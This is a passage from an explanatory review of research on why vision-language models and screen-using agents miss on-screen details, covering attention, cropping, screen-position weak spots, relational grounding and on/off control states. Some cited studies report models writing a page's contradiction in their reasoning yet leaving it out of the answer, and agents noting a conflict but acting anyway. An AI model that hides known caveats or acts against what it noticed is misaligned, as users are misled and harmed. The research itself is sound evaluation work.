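Shin ran the experiments in June 2026, but several of the models were already old. GPT-4o, which produced the most striking results, dates from 2024. All the models tested are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the percentages may not apply to those two.

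Newer models may not have solved the problem, since GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o in the answers it completed. Shin finds that model family predicted the gap better than model size did, with Anthropic's models omitting less. But Anthropic's models differed from one another. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 obeyed the strict instruction every time, while Opus 4.8 almost never did.

### The nearest test on interfaces

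None of Shin's images was a screenshot of software, and nobody seems to have published the same experiment on screenshots. *MixRea* (2026) also tests language models for inattentional blindness, using 2,246 multiple-choice questions that mix explicit and implicit information. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached only 42.8% consistency. But Shin points out that this benchmark does not first establish that a model could have reported the cue it missed.

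The closest test is in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025). Part of it uses 272 pictures of web pages, slides and posters that contradict themselves. On one shopping page, the title advertises a MAC lipstick but the brand field reads "Petansy". The task is to find the brand, and a good answer mentions the conflict. The second brand name is qualifying information, because it gives the reader a reason not to rely on the first. Both halves of the contradiction are on the screen in these pages, so Shin's dismissal of the test's hidden problems as defects of the prompt doesn't fit them.

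OpenAI's o3 mentioned the conflict in 25.4% of its ordinary answers, but when asked directly whether the page contained a contradiction relevant to the task, it answered yes 75.4% of the time. If those yes answers reflect real detection, o3 could detect the conflict but did not mention it on at least half of the pages. GPT-4o answered yes to the direct question slightly less often (28.7%) than it mentioned the conflict in ordinary answers (32.4%).

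The direct question is a weak check, however, because all 272 pages contained a contradiction and a model that always said yes would have scored 100%. Yan, Fan and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Multimodal Inconsistency Reasoning (MMIR)*, the benchmark that supplied the pages, by asking models to find the inconsistent element themselves. On web pages, o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, succeeded 47.9% of the time and GPT-4o 25.0%. GPT-4o may therefore have failed to detect the conflict in many of the cases where it did not mention it, and such failures are not omissions in Shin's sense.

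The models' written reasoning gives more direct evidence. In another run, *Hidden in Plain Sight* had the models think step by step and put their reasoning and final answer in separate sections. o3 noted the page's contradiction in 40.8% of its reasoning sections but only 5.9% of its answers. For GPT-4o the figures were 44.5% and 7.0%. In at least a third of cases, then, each model wrote down the contradiction but left it out of its answer, so a user who saw only the answer would not learn of it. The format may have encouraged this by providing a separate place for doubts, since both models mentioned the contradiction far more often when they answered freely.

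## Is missed information unseen, or seen and not used?

Missed information is sometimes unseen and sometimes seen but not used. In small open models, researchers have often found that a missed detail reached the model but had too little effect on its answer. In other cases, the detail was so small that the visual tokens no longer contained it. A sharper screenshot can help if a caption was illegible, but it may do little if the model could read the caption and didn't use it.

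Most of this evidence comes from photographs and from models with roughly 3 to 13 billion parameters. Outsiders can't inspect the internals of Claude, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini.

### How a model divides its attention

A vision-language model writes its answer one token at a time, each token being a word or part of a word. For each one it draws on the earlier tokens, including the visual tokens, and attention weights set how much it takes from each. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, give the standard formula, which in simplified form is

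α_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_m exp(s_m), where s_j = (q · k_j) / √d.

Here q is a list of numbers computed from the token the model is processing, k_j is a similar list for the earlier token j, and d is the length of each list. The score s_j is high when the two lists match well. The softmax formula turns the scores into positive weights α_j that add up to 1. A model repeats this calculation in many parallel units, called attention heads, in every layer.

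The dashboard screenshot has 1,560 visual tokens, with about 50 for the green number and six for the caption. If, in one head, each number token scores 3, each caption token scores 1 and every other token scores 0, the weights are as follows, ignoring the text of the request.

| Part of the screenshot | Tokens | Score of each | exp(score) | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green number | 50 | 3 | 20.1 | 39.8% |
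| Caption | 6 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.65% |
| Everything else | 1,504 | 0 | 1.0 | 59.6% |

The rest of the screen gets most of the weight despite its low scores, simply because there is so much of it.

Whether 0.65% is a lot depends on the baseline. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, divide the attention inside the relevant region by the average for all regions of the same size. If every token had equal weight, the caption would get 6/1,560, or 0.38%, so its ratio is

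0.65 / 0.38 ≈ 1.7.

The number's ratio is about 12. A ratio above 1 means a region gets more than its share, but it can still get very little.

Zhang and colleagues also correct for patches that get high weight whatever the question. Before computing the ratio, they run the model again with the instruction "Write a general description of the image" and divide each patch's weight by its weight in that second run.

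### The right place and the wrong answer

Zhang and colleagues measured this ratio in four open models from 2023, using TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. In most layers, the ratio for the region containing the answer was well above 1, and it was about as high when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly. They conclude that these models usually locate small text but fail to make out its details.

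Accuracy depended on the size of the answer's text. The team grouped the questions by how much of the image that text covered, counting less than 0.5% as small and at least 5% as large. The dashboard caption covers about 0.1% of the shrunken screenshot, so it would count as small. The team then cut out the smallest square containing the answer, enlarged it, and gave it to the model along with the original image.

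| Model | Small text, image only | Small text, with crop | Large text, image only | Large text, with crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12% | 56% | 36% | 46% |
| InstructBLIP | 22% | 70% | 45% | 53% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39% | 70% | 51% | 57% |
| Qwen-VL | 56% | 70% | 69% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 76% | 69% | 72% |

Cropping greatly improved the older models' reading of small text, and Zhang and colleagues take this as proof that size causes the errors. But the crop also removes everything except the answer, so the model doesn't have to work out where to look. This may be why cropping helped with large text too.

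In a further test, the model's own attention determined the crop, without human help. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 42.4% to 62.3% on V*, a benchmark of small details in large photographs. A model's attention can therefore locate a useful region even when the model would otherwise answer wrongly. On scanned documents, accuracy rose only from 16.0% to 19.6%. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every image to 336 by 336 pixels, which would leave the caption from a 4K dashboard about two pixels tall. Current models receive far more detail, so they may fail less often for this reason.

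### Does more attention bring better answers?

In *Do MLLMs Really See It*, Ou, Wan and colleagues (2026) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that misplaced attention is a main cause of errors. They compared several newer models on part of GQA, a set of questions about objects in photographs. Models that gave more weight to the object being asked about were more accurate, but every model gave it little weight.

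Their score starts from r, the average weight on the target's tokens divided by the average over the whole image. The published formula simplifies to

r² / (r² + 1),

so a target with merely average weight scores 0.5, and one with twice the average scores 0.8.

The two findings are compatible. Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers from the same model, while Ou and colleagues compared averages for different models. Suppose one model gives the target twice the average attention weight and gets 40% of questions right, while another gives it four times the average and gets 60% right. Accuracy rises with attention across the two models, but each model could still give the target the same weight whether its answer is right or wrong.

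The two studies also differed in which layers they measured and when. Zhang and colleagues looked at nearly all layers just before the model wrote its first answer token. Ou and colleagues looked only at the final layer and averaged over everything the model wrote, including its reasoning. A model could find the right region at the start and then use it less and less as it writes.

Ou and colleagues tested whether attention to the relevant region of an image causes accuracy. A correlation between models can't show this, since better models differ in many ways. On 100 random GQA questions, they scaled down the attention weights that Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, gave to the relevant region. Accuracy fell from 14% to 11% when the weights were halved, to 10% when they were cut to a tenth and to 3% when they were set to zero.

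This is better evidence that the model needs the region, although the drop is only eleven answers. A control that weakened equally large irrelevant regions would make the evidence more convincing. The experiment also can't show that more attention would have corrected the 86 answers that were already wrong.

### Why a crop helps

*InCue* (Wu, Yu and Latecki, 2026) tests what happens when attention on the target increases. It starts from the cropping result, which has at least three possible explanations. A crop may restore detail lost when the image shrank, let the vision encoder (the component that turns patches into visual tokens) process the same detail at a larger size, or draw the model's attention to information it already had.

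One test for lost detail compared a crop from the original photograph with a crop from the shrunken image the model had already received. Enlarging the shrunken version adds no detail, but both crops gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B large gains on V*, and the crop from the original was only 0.5 percentage points better. Most of the benefit in this test evidently did not come from restored detail.

Instead of enlarging the relevant region, they then gave LLaVA-1.5 the unchanged image with a second copy of that region's visual tokens. Accuracy rose by 12.1 points, compared with 2.3 points when they copied the same number of tokens from the whole image. The copies contain no new information, but they increase the region's share of the attention. In the dashboard example, duplicating the caption's six tokens would raise the caption's share from 0.65% to about 1.3%. Raising the region's attention scores directly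 gave a similar gain, which supports this explanation.

So some of the missed information was already in the model. Wu and colleagues' method, InCue, is meant to recover it by adjusting the existing visual tokens until more attention falls on the likely target. On V*, with 576 visual tokens per image, InCue raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 61.3% to 66.5%. A well-tuned version of the automatic cropping method raised it from the same baseline to 75.9%. Underused information therefore probably explains only part of the errors that cropping fixes, and processing the region at a larger size must help too.

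### High weight with little influence

Heat maps of attention weights are easy to misread. Kang and colleagues found that models give high weight to certain image patches unrelated to the words they are processing. In one picture, the same patches got high weight for both "knife" and "cup". Most such patches lie in the background. Kang and colleagues call them visual attention sinks, after a similar effect in text models, where punctuation and the start-of-text marker get high weight.

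When Kang and colleagues blocked the model from drawing on the sinks, its performance hardly changed. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen patches made performance much worse. Without this comparison, the first result might only show that the model can spare a few patches.

The explanation is that the weight is only half of what a token contributes. The head multiplies each weight by the content it takes from that token, so the contribution is

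α_j × v_j,

where v_j stands for the content. Suppose a blank patch has a weight of 0.30 and content of size 0.1, while the caption has a weight of 0.05 and content of size 2. The blank patch contributes 0.03 and the caption 0.10. A heat map would show the blank patch as six times more important, although it contributes less than a third as much. Kang and colleagues measured these products and found that the sinks did contribute less than other visual tokens.

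Sinks may also help explain the low scores that Ou and colleagues report. Their baseline is the average weight over the whole image, and sinks raise that average without affecting the answer much.

Even a map of contributions would not fully explain an answer. Some tokens gather information from all over the image, as Zhang and colleagues note from earlier research, so a token's position may not match the content it carries. A later layer can also override what an earlier one picked up. To find out what caused an answer, a researcher has to change something and see whether the answer changes.

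### Attention on software screens

In *GUI-AIMA*, Zhou, Lai and colleagues (2025) made such a change in a model that works with screenshots. They had trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to choose where to click from its own attention weights instead of writing out coordinates. Afterwards they ranked the attention heads by how strongly each linked the instruction to the screenshot, and kept only some. They tested the model on ScreenSpot-v2 and the harder ScreenSpot-Pro, in which a model must find the screen element that an instruction describes.

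| Heads kept | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| All | 92.1% | 53.8% |
| Top 30% | 91.0% | 53.5% |
| Bottom 30% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

Nearly all the useful signal comes from the highest-ranked attention heads, mostly in the middle and late layers, so a map averaged over every head can hide it. But Zhou, Lai and colleagues trained this model to point with its attention, and the signal might be distributed differently in a model without that training. The heads used to find a button may also differ from those used to read the caption beside it.

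Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *V2P*, studied a model that often let its attention stray to the background. Softmax makes this costly because the weights must add up to 1. If the score of a background patch i rises slightly, the target's weight falls at a rate of

α_target × α_i.

One patch makes little difference, but a screenshot has many. If every background score in the dashboard example rose from 0 to 0.5, the green number's share would drop from 40% to 29% and the caption's from 0.65% to 0.47%.

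Chen and colleagues added a training penalty for attention outside the target and a reward for attention near its centre. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 44.6% to 52.5%. They then examined 182 tasks that the new model got right and the old one got wrong. They attributed 92 of the old model's errors (50.5%) to background distraction and 65 (35.7%) to attention that did not separate an element's centre from its edges.

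Those percentages describe only the errors that the new training fixed, and the team designed that training to fix these two problems. The old model failed about 876 of the benchmark's 1,581 tasks, so the 92 cases are roughly a tenth of its failures. The measured attention also comes from an extra module that selects where to click, so it may not match what the language model uses when it reads.

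Both methods train a model to focus on one target. If the target is the green number, the caption counts as background and the training pushes attention away from it. That makes sense for clicking, but it could make a model worse at noticing qualifying information. ScreenSpot scores don't measure this effect, because they depend only on whether the click lands inside the target.

### When expectation overrides the image

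More attention does not always correct an answer. Wu and colleagues describe several ways in which InCue failed on V*. In some cases, attention moved to a very small target, but the model's preference for the right answer barely changed. They conclude that the visual tokens had already lost the detail, which happened mainly when the model had only 576 of them. In other cases, the model's prior associations outweighed the image, such as that fire hydrants are red and tablecloths are white. Sometimes the preference for the right answer grew, but it was too weak at the start for the model to choose that answer.

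Wu and colleagues present these as examples and don't count how often each occurs. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the conflict between image and expectation in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*. They used 197 pairs of pictures, each with an original and a copy edited to change a familiar count, such as an ostrich given a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the originals, and in 131 of those cases it gave the same answer for the edited copy.

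The team then trained small separate networks, called probes, to read the count from the model's internal state at each layer. When the model wrongly gave the familiar count, a reliable probe in a middle layer gave the correct count a probability above 50% in 49.8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for a 7-billion-parameter version. In those cases, information about the extra leg had reached the language model, but later layers favoured the familiar answer. The remaining cases are unclear, because the model may have missed the leg or the probe may have failed to detect it.

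A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Zhou, Zhang and Wang therefore ran the 3-billion-parameter model on an ordinary picture and replaced part of its internal state at a given layer with the state from the edited version. If the state at that layer affects the answer, the swap should move the model towards the count in the edited picture. Swaps in early and middle layers had almost no effect. The effect grew in later layers and jumped sharply at layer 27, mostly because of that layer's attention step.

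Even the largest effect was small. A swap at the last layer should reproduce the model's output for the edited picture, so it measures the total effect of the edit. On average it raised the score of the correct count, relative to the familiar one, by 0.301. That multiplies the odds by

exp(0.301) ≈ 1.35.

If the model favoured two legs over three by 100 to 1, the extra leg would reduce that to about 74 to 1.

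The weak effect in the middle layers is harder to interpret because each swap replaced the state of only the last token in the prompt. Later layers could still use the visual tokens of the ordinary picture and overwrite the new information. The experiment is good evidence that late layers determine the answer, but weaker evidence that the model does not use the information in its middle layers.

Zhou, Zhang and Wang also tried a test that needs no access to the model's internals. They blurred the images of twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until even outlines were unrecognisable. Depending on the model, between 28.7% and 48.1% of answers stayed the same at every level of blur. On RePOPE, which asks whether an object is in a photograph, the unchanged answers were 93.3% correct, while overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%. The 93.3% is not very surprising, because an answer that never changes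 is right under blur whenever it was right on the sharp image. The share of unchanged answers is more informative, because it shows how many answers did not depend on the detail that the blur removed.

### Failing to see and failing to know

A model can also recognise what is in an image but lack the knowledge to answer. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev et al., 2026) uses a sequence of questions about photographs to separate failures of recognition from failures of knowledge. In one example, a model recognises a pale tussock moth, which is native to Europe and Asia, but answers that it comes from the East Coast of North America.

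The testers first ask the model whether the photograph shows the correct species, person or place, then ask the same about three wrong ones. To pass, the model must answer yes to the first question and no to the other three, which random guessing would achieve one time in sixteen. If it passes but got the original question wrong, the testers ask that question again with the name included, for instance "Where is the pale tussock moth native to?" A correct answer suggests that the model had learned the fact but failed to retrieve it from the picture.

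The table gives the range across four open models.

| Result | Plants and animals | People, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the subject | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Recognised it, but wrong even when given the name | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |
| Recognised it, and right when given the name | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |

Missing knowledge was the most common problem, partly because the questions ask for obscure facts. The errors in the last row come closest to cases where a model sees information but doesn't use it. The row may overcount such cases, because the recognition question supplies a name that the model might not have come up with unaided. Vo and colleagues describe the categories as diagnostic labels, which do not establish the cause of each error.

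The same sequence would work for a dashboard, even with models that outsiders can't inspect. If an agent leaves out the caption and can't read it when asked directly, the detail was probably lost before or during encoding, and a closer view may help. If it can read the caption, the tester repeats the original request with the caption typed out as text. If the agent now mentions the three-day-old date, it had trouble using the information from the image. If it still answers "Yes, 99.98%", it either doesn't understand that the date matters or, as in Shin's radiology texts, treats the narrow request as a reason to leave it out.

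## Does the position of an element affect whether an agent finds it?

Position affects whether the open models that researchers have tested find an element. In *SCREENHAYSTACK*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) moved the same icon around a screenshot, and each of their five models often missed it in certain regions. Other experiments suggest that describing an element by its neighbour causes even more trouble than putting it in an awkward place.

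### The same icon in 1,600 places

Li and colleagues pasted a small target onto a screenshot and asked each model to click it. They used ten screenshots, each 3,360 by 1,924 pixels, and three targets: a red star, a red "OK" circle and a clock with its name beside it. Each target appeared in every cell of a 40-by-40 grid on every screenshot, which gives

10 × 3 × 40 × 40 = 48,000 trials,

or 30 per cell. The target and the request stayed the same, so if a model keeps missing in one part of the grid, the location is probably to blame.

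The team calls a cell a blind zone if the model hits fewer than 80% of the targets in it. "Weak region" is a fairer name, since three of the five models still hit about two-thirds of the targets there. The first column of results in the table is calculated from the published figures. In the last two columns, which cover real software, a weak region is instead the worst fifth of each model's cells.

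| Model | Hits, whole grid | Cells below 80% | Hits in those cells | Real targets outside worst fifth | Real targets inside worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92% | 8% | 71% | 52.9% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 61% | 46% | 19% | 54.7% | 47.6% |
| GTA1-7B | 79% | 46% | 67% | 49.0% | 34.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 73% | 63% | 65% | 40.9% | 30.6% |
| UI-Venus-Ground-7B | 86% | 22% | 47% | 50.7% | 41.9% |

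Position affected Qwen3-VL-32B most severely. It hit 19% of the targets in its weak cells, many of which form a band near the middle of the screen, and about 96% everywhere else. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B had only a few scattered weak spots, even though its test used smaller icons. GTA1 and UI-TARS did worse towards the right, and UI-Venus had a narrow vertical weak strip. The weak regions differ so much between models that a designer couldn't choose one caption position that is safe for all of them.

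The size of a weak region can mislead because each cell had only 30 trials. If GTA1 were equally accurate everywhere, at its average of 79%, about 45% of its cells would still fall below 80% by chance. In the test, 46% did. The locations of the weak cells are better evidence that position matters. When Li and colleagues repeated the procedure for UI-Venus on ten new screenshots, 82% of the cells in either the old or the new map of its worst fifth were in both. For two randomly chosen fifths, the figure would be about 11%.

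### Real targets and moved targets

The maps also predicted failures on ScreenSpot-Pro, the benchmark of professional software. All five models did worse on targets inside their worst fifth, by 11.3 percentage points on average. Qwen3-VL-8B had the largest gap, at 16.1 points.

Part of the 16.1-point accuracy gap between targets inside and outside Qwen3-VL-8B's weak region comes from the mix of icons and text. The model is much less accurate on icons than on text, and the published accuracies imply that icons made up about 52% of the targets inside the region but only 35% of those outside. The gap was 7.1 points for text alone and 9.9 for icons alone, so position probably accounts for about half of the total.

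Moving the same target is a cleaner test. Li and colleagues shifted the whole screenshot and brought whatever fell off one edge back in at the opposite edge. The new horizontal position is

x′ = (x + Δx) mod W,

where W is the width of the screenshot. On a screen 3,840 pixels wide, a shift of 1,000 moves a button from x = 3,500 to x = 660. Moving targets into a weak region lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on average, and moving them out raised it by 8.1. Shifts that kept a target on the same side of the boundary changed accuracy by less than one point, so the odd-looking wrapped screenshots can't explain the effect. The smaller gain from moving targets out makes sense if many of them were hard to find anywhere.

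Ordinary changes to a window can have a similar effect. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) displayed web pages at 70% zoom, and three models with 7 billion parameters lost between 3 and 8 points. Some clicks landed where the target had been before the zoom, which suggests that the models had partly memorised positions. But the zoom also halves a target's area, so size may explain some of the loss.

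Position can matter even when a model doesn't have to click. In *Beyond the Vision Encoder*, Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025) placed a picture that matched a caption in each position of a three-by-three grid in turn, and asked models whether any picture in the grid matched the caption. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered yes between 68.0% and 76.2% of the time, depending on the position. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy varied by only about four percentage points.

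### Gaps in the training data

Toolbars, menus and dialog buttons tend to occupy the same parts of a screen, so a model's training data may include few targets elsewhere. Li and colleagues could not check this directly because developers keep much of their training data private. They instead trained models to click an icon, leaving out examples from certain positions, and then tested the models across the whole screen.

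| Model | Horizontal range missing | Vertical range missing | Two-dimensional patch missing | Patch filled in again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.4% | 95.3% | 77.4% | 94.1% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 76.9% | 79.3% | 53.9% | 82.2% |

Both models performed fairly well when the gap in examples affected only one coordinate, but much worse when a whole region of the screen had no examples. Adding examples in that region restored most of the lost performance.

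This shows that uneven training can create weak regions, though not that it created the ones in the released models. The team tested two other explanations on Qwen models and found little support for either. Targets near the boundaries between visual tokens were not consistently harder, and misses in weak regions did not share a direction. Zhu and colleagues attribute the position effects they found to the language model handling visual tokens in order, which prevents earlier tokens from drawing on later ones.

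Adding training examples with targets in the screen regions where a model is weak helped only a little in realistic training. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on Click-100k, a set of about 101,000 clicking examples, which raised its ScreenSpot-Pro score from 50.3% to 59.5%. Adding 23,392 examples with randomly moved targets brought the score to 60.4%, while placing the targets in the model's weak regions instead brought it to 61.5%. Choosing the positions therefore added about 1.1 points, or 17 of the benchmark's 1,581 tasks, although it beat random placement in all three training runs.

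Extra training doesn't always help. When Wang and colleagues trained UI-TARS on pages with altered styles, zoom and text size, its accuracy fell, and it fell further when they used more examples. Both teams trained only a small set of added weights, so that method alone can't explain the different results. Wang and colleagues started with a model that already had extensive interface training, so it may have had more ability to lose.

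The five models in the position experiment are also well behind the best current ones. None scored much above 50% on ScreenSpot-Pro, whereas *GroundAnything* (2026) reports 93.17% for GPT-6 Astra. A model that misses only 7% of targets could still miss more of them in one part of the screen, but nobody seems to have published results by screen position for such a model.

### One changed relation

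Jahin and Parvez wrote paired instructions to test whether a model can find an element from its relation to another. For example, one instruction asks for the element to the right of the "break debugger" icon, and its partner asks for the one to the left. The pairs cover seven kinds of relation, with 290 instructions on real screenshots and 704 on artificial ones. A model that always clicked the more conspicuous of the two candidates would score 50%.

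None of the 19 models reached that level. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, got 31% of the instructions right, and 32% of 185 that human annotators had checked. Jahin and Parvez also recorded where every click landed. The table combines all 19 models; the remaining few percent of answers contained no usable coordinates.

| Relation | Correct candidate | Wrong candidate | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 14.8% | 1.6% | 83.2% |
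| Above or below | 16.1% | 1.7% | 79.2% |
| Order in a list | 31.1% | 6.8% | 60.3% |
| Nearest or farthest | 6.1% | 0.7% | 92.4% |
| Same row or column | 4.7% | 1.7% | 92.5% |
| Inside or outside | 3.2% | 2.6% | 91.9% |
| Visible or partly hidden | 6.1% | 4.9% | 88.1% |

Distraction by a more salient element nearby does not seem to be the main reason agents miss the right one here. When the wrong candidate was the more conspicuous of the two, clicks landed on it at most 6.8% of the time. For most relations, a model that hit either candidate usually hit the right one. The exceptions were containment and partly hidden elements, where it hit the right one about half the time.

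The result doesn't rule out salience altogether, because a third element could have attracted the click. A common error was clicking the element named in the instruction instead of its neighbour, which accounted for 28% of Opus 4.7's failures and 21% of GPT-5's. Wang and colleagues saw models make a similar error, clicking a "First Name" label instead of the field below it. In these cases, wording seems to influence the click more than size or colour does. Visual prominence may explain the results for one pair with two "Reset" buttons, one partly hidden behind a dialog. Four leading models clicked the partly hidden button both times.

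Many of the other clicks that landed on neither candidate were near misses, at least on the artificial screens. Claude Haiku 4.5 hit the target there 36% of the time but came within two target diagonals of its centre 76% of the time. On real screenshots, where the targets were much smaller, it came that close only 23% of the time. A click outside the target can still work. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) found that 6.4% of the clicks that ScreenSpot-v2 rejected would have had the right outcome, and 14.4% on web pages.

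### People, marks and named targets

The human score of 96.9% and Opus 4.7's 32% aren't directly comparable because the tasks were different. The annotators saw two boxes and chose one, while the models had to find the right spot on the whole screen. Opus clicked inside one of the two boxes on 62 of the 185 checked instructions, and it chose correctly on 60 of those (96.8%). That is a closer comparison, but it favors the model because those 62 instructions were probably among the easier ones, while the annotators answered all 185.

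Marking the two candidates with numbers nearly tripled GPT-5's accuracy and also helped two smaller models. Accuracy rose from 22% to 57% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 10% to 52% for OS-Atlas-Base-7B. Opus 4.7 improved only from 31% to 40%, which could be chance. Jahin and Parvez suggest that Opus already finds elements in much the way the marks encourage. But guessing between two marks would give 50%, so the marks or the answer format may have confused Opus.

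Wang and colleagues asked for the same element first by name and then by its relation to a neighbouring element, on 390 steps from real websites. Comparing the two helps check what "failing to find" an element means.

| Model | Element named | Element described by its neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 45.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 35.0% |

These models could usually find the element when given its name, but they had much more trouble finding it from the element next to it. This is worrying for the dashboard, because only the caption's position beside the green number shows what it refers to.

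Newer models may have largely overcome the effect of position, at least on simple layouts. *PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) included 60 spreadsheet targets that models had to find relative to another part of the sheet. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 both hit 98.3% of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol hit 96.7%. Spreadsheets are an easy case because their numbered rows and lettered columns let a model work out the target's address.

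Differences in set-up can also make a model look worse than it is. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 3.1% overall on *PointerBench* because it mostly gave coordinates on a scale of 0 to 1,000 instead of in pixels, as instructed. Converting them raised its score to 78.1%. Jahin and Parvez converted each model's coordinates, so the low scores in their test may have a different cause. Still, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 22% in their test and averaged 72% in *PointerBench*, so the lower figure is a poor guide to how well it finds elements in general.

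### Finding a target and reading beside it

None of the clicking tests measures whether an agent would read the caption on the dashboard. An agent could click the green number perfectly without reading the caption, or read the caption but be unable to click it accurately. In *PointerBench*, Fable 5 hit 90.2% of the words it had to find in documents, but only 64.7% of the positions where it had to place a text cursor. An agent that misses the gap between two letters may still be able to read them.

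Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, tested reading separately from searching by drawing a thick red ring around each piece of text. On an image small enough not to be shrunk, Claude Sonnet 5.5 could read half of the five-character codes when their capitals were 4.2 pixels tall. All seven models tested reached that level at 6 pixels or less. Such models should therefore be able to read the nine-pixel caption on the shrunken dashboard if something directs them to it. However, the codes were black on a plain white background, whereas a pale grey caption on a crowded page has less contrast and nothing marking its position.

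## Can agents tell what state a control is in?

Agents can often tell what state a control is in when asked directly, but many ignore that state when they act. If a user tells an agent to turn on Wi-Fi and it is already on, the agent should leave the switch alone, because a click would turn Wi-Fi off. To get this right, the agent has to find the switch, see how it is set, compare that with the request, and do nothing if they already match.

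### Switches that already match the request

*See, Think, Act* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tests this situation using 40,918 switches, checkboxes and other on/off controls from public collections of phone screenshots. The researchers wrote two instructions for each control, one to turn it on and one to turn it off. One of the two requires a click. For the other, the control is already in the requested state, so the agent should report that the task is complete. This produced 81,836 examples, and the researchers used 8,184 for testing and the rest for training.

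An agent that always clicks would choose the right kind of action half the time, so a single accuracy score can hide a strong bias. Three of the study's measures show the errors in each direction:

missed change = reports of "complete" / tests that need a click

needless click = clicks anywhere / tests that need no click

wrong flip = clicks on the control itself / tests that need no click

| Model | Missed change | Needless click | Wrong flip | Hit the control when a click was needed |
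|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.8% | 36.1% | 3.0% | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 60.1% | 9.3% | 21.9% |
| Qwen-2-VL-72B | 3.7% | 20.7% | 6.3% | 53.9% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 1.3% | 64.1% | 28.7% | 52.1% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 1.7% | 48.3% | 17.6% | 54.9% |

Every model was much more likely to click needlessly than to miss a change. GPT-5 flipped only 3% of the controls that were already right, but this is largely because its aim was poor. If its needless clicks had hit the control as often as OS-Atlas's did, about 45% of the time, it would have flipped

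0.361 × 0.45 ≈ 16%

of them. A needless click that misses the switch isn't necessarily harmless either, since it may press something else.

### Knowing the state and clicking anyway

A needless click might mean the agent misread the switch. Wu and colleagues also ran the test with the control's current state written into the prompt, so that the agent didn't have to read it from the image. The table shows how often each model still clicked needlessly, and the effects of special training and of a prompt to pay attention to the state. A dash means the study reports no result.

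| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt to attend to the state | Prompt that gives the state | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.1% | 15.0% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.1% | 33.1% | – | – |
| Qwen-2-VL-72B | 20.7% | 21.0% | 7.7% | – |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 64.1% | 43.6% | 61.7% | 3.5% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 48.3% | 27.8% | 42.7% | 3.5% |

Telling OS-Atlas what state a control was in barely helped, so misreading the state can explain few of its needless clicks. It did better when the prompt told it to consider the state than when the prompt told it what the state was. The reverse was true of Qwen-2-VL-72B, which did better when given the state, so misreading probably caused more of its errors.

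Wu and colleagues conclude that prompting brings no fundamental improvement. That is fair for their main score, which also requires an accurate click, but it seems too harsh for needless clicks. With prompting, GPT-5's needless clicks fell by more than half, while its missed changes rose only from 2.8% to 4.3%.

Agents are also reluctant to stop in tasks that don't involve switches. Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, gave agents instructions that the screen contradicted, such as a request to click the red button when every button was blue. GPT-5 correctly stopped in 1.1% of these cases. When prompted to check first whether the request was feasible, it stopped in 48.4%, with no change in its success on ordinary tasks. Some agents mentioned the conflict in their reasoning but acted anyway.

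### What training changed

Wu and colleagues trained four small open agents to write down, before acting, the control's current state, the state the user wants, and whether the two differ. Needless clicks fell to between 2.5% and 3.7%, while missed changes rose slightly, to between 4.2% and 5.5%. When the team left the current state out of OS-Atlas's training, its needless clicks still fell from 64.1% to 16.0%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on describing that state.

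The trained agents' scores are higher than accurate reading should produce. Two models labelled the controls, and the team kept only the labels they agreed on. People checked 200 of these and found that 91% of the states were right. An agent that read every control perfectly would match about 91% of the labels, but the trained OS-Atlas chose the labelled kind of action 96.1% of the time. It had probably learned some of the labelling models' mistakes. Qwen-2-VL-72B was one of those two models, so its score may also be inflated.

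Results were more modest in a small live test of 20 tasks in an Android emulator. Training raised OS-Atlas's score from 2 to 11 and AgentCPM-GUI-8B's from 4 to 8.5, with half credit for completing half of a two-part task. UI-TARS improved only from 7 to 8, although its needless clicks had almost disappeared on the screenshots. Only four tasks, including the Wi-Fi example, began with the setting already correct. Most of the others tested whether the agent could find and change a setting.

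### Exact settings on 23 kinds of control

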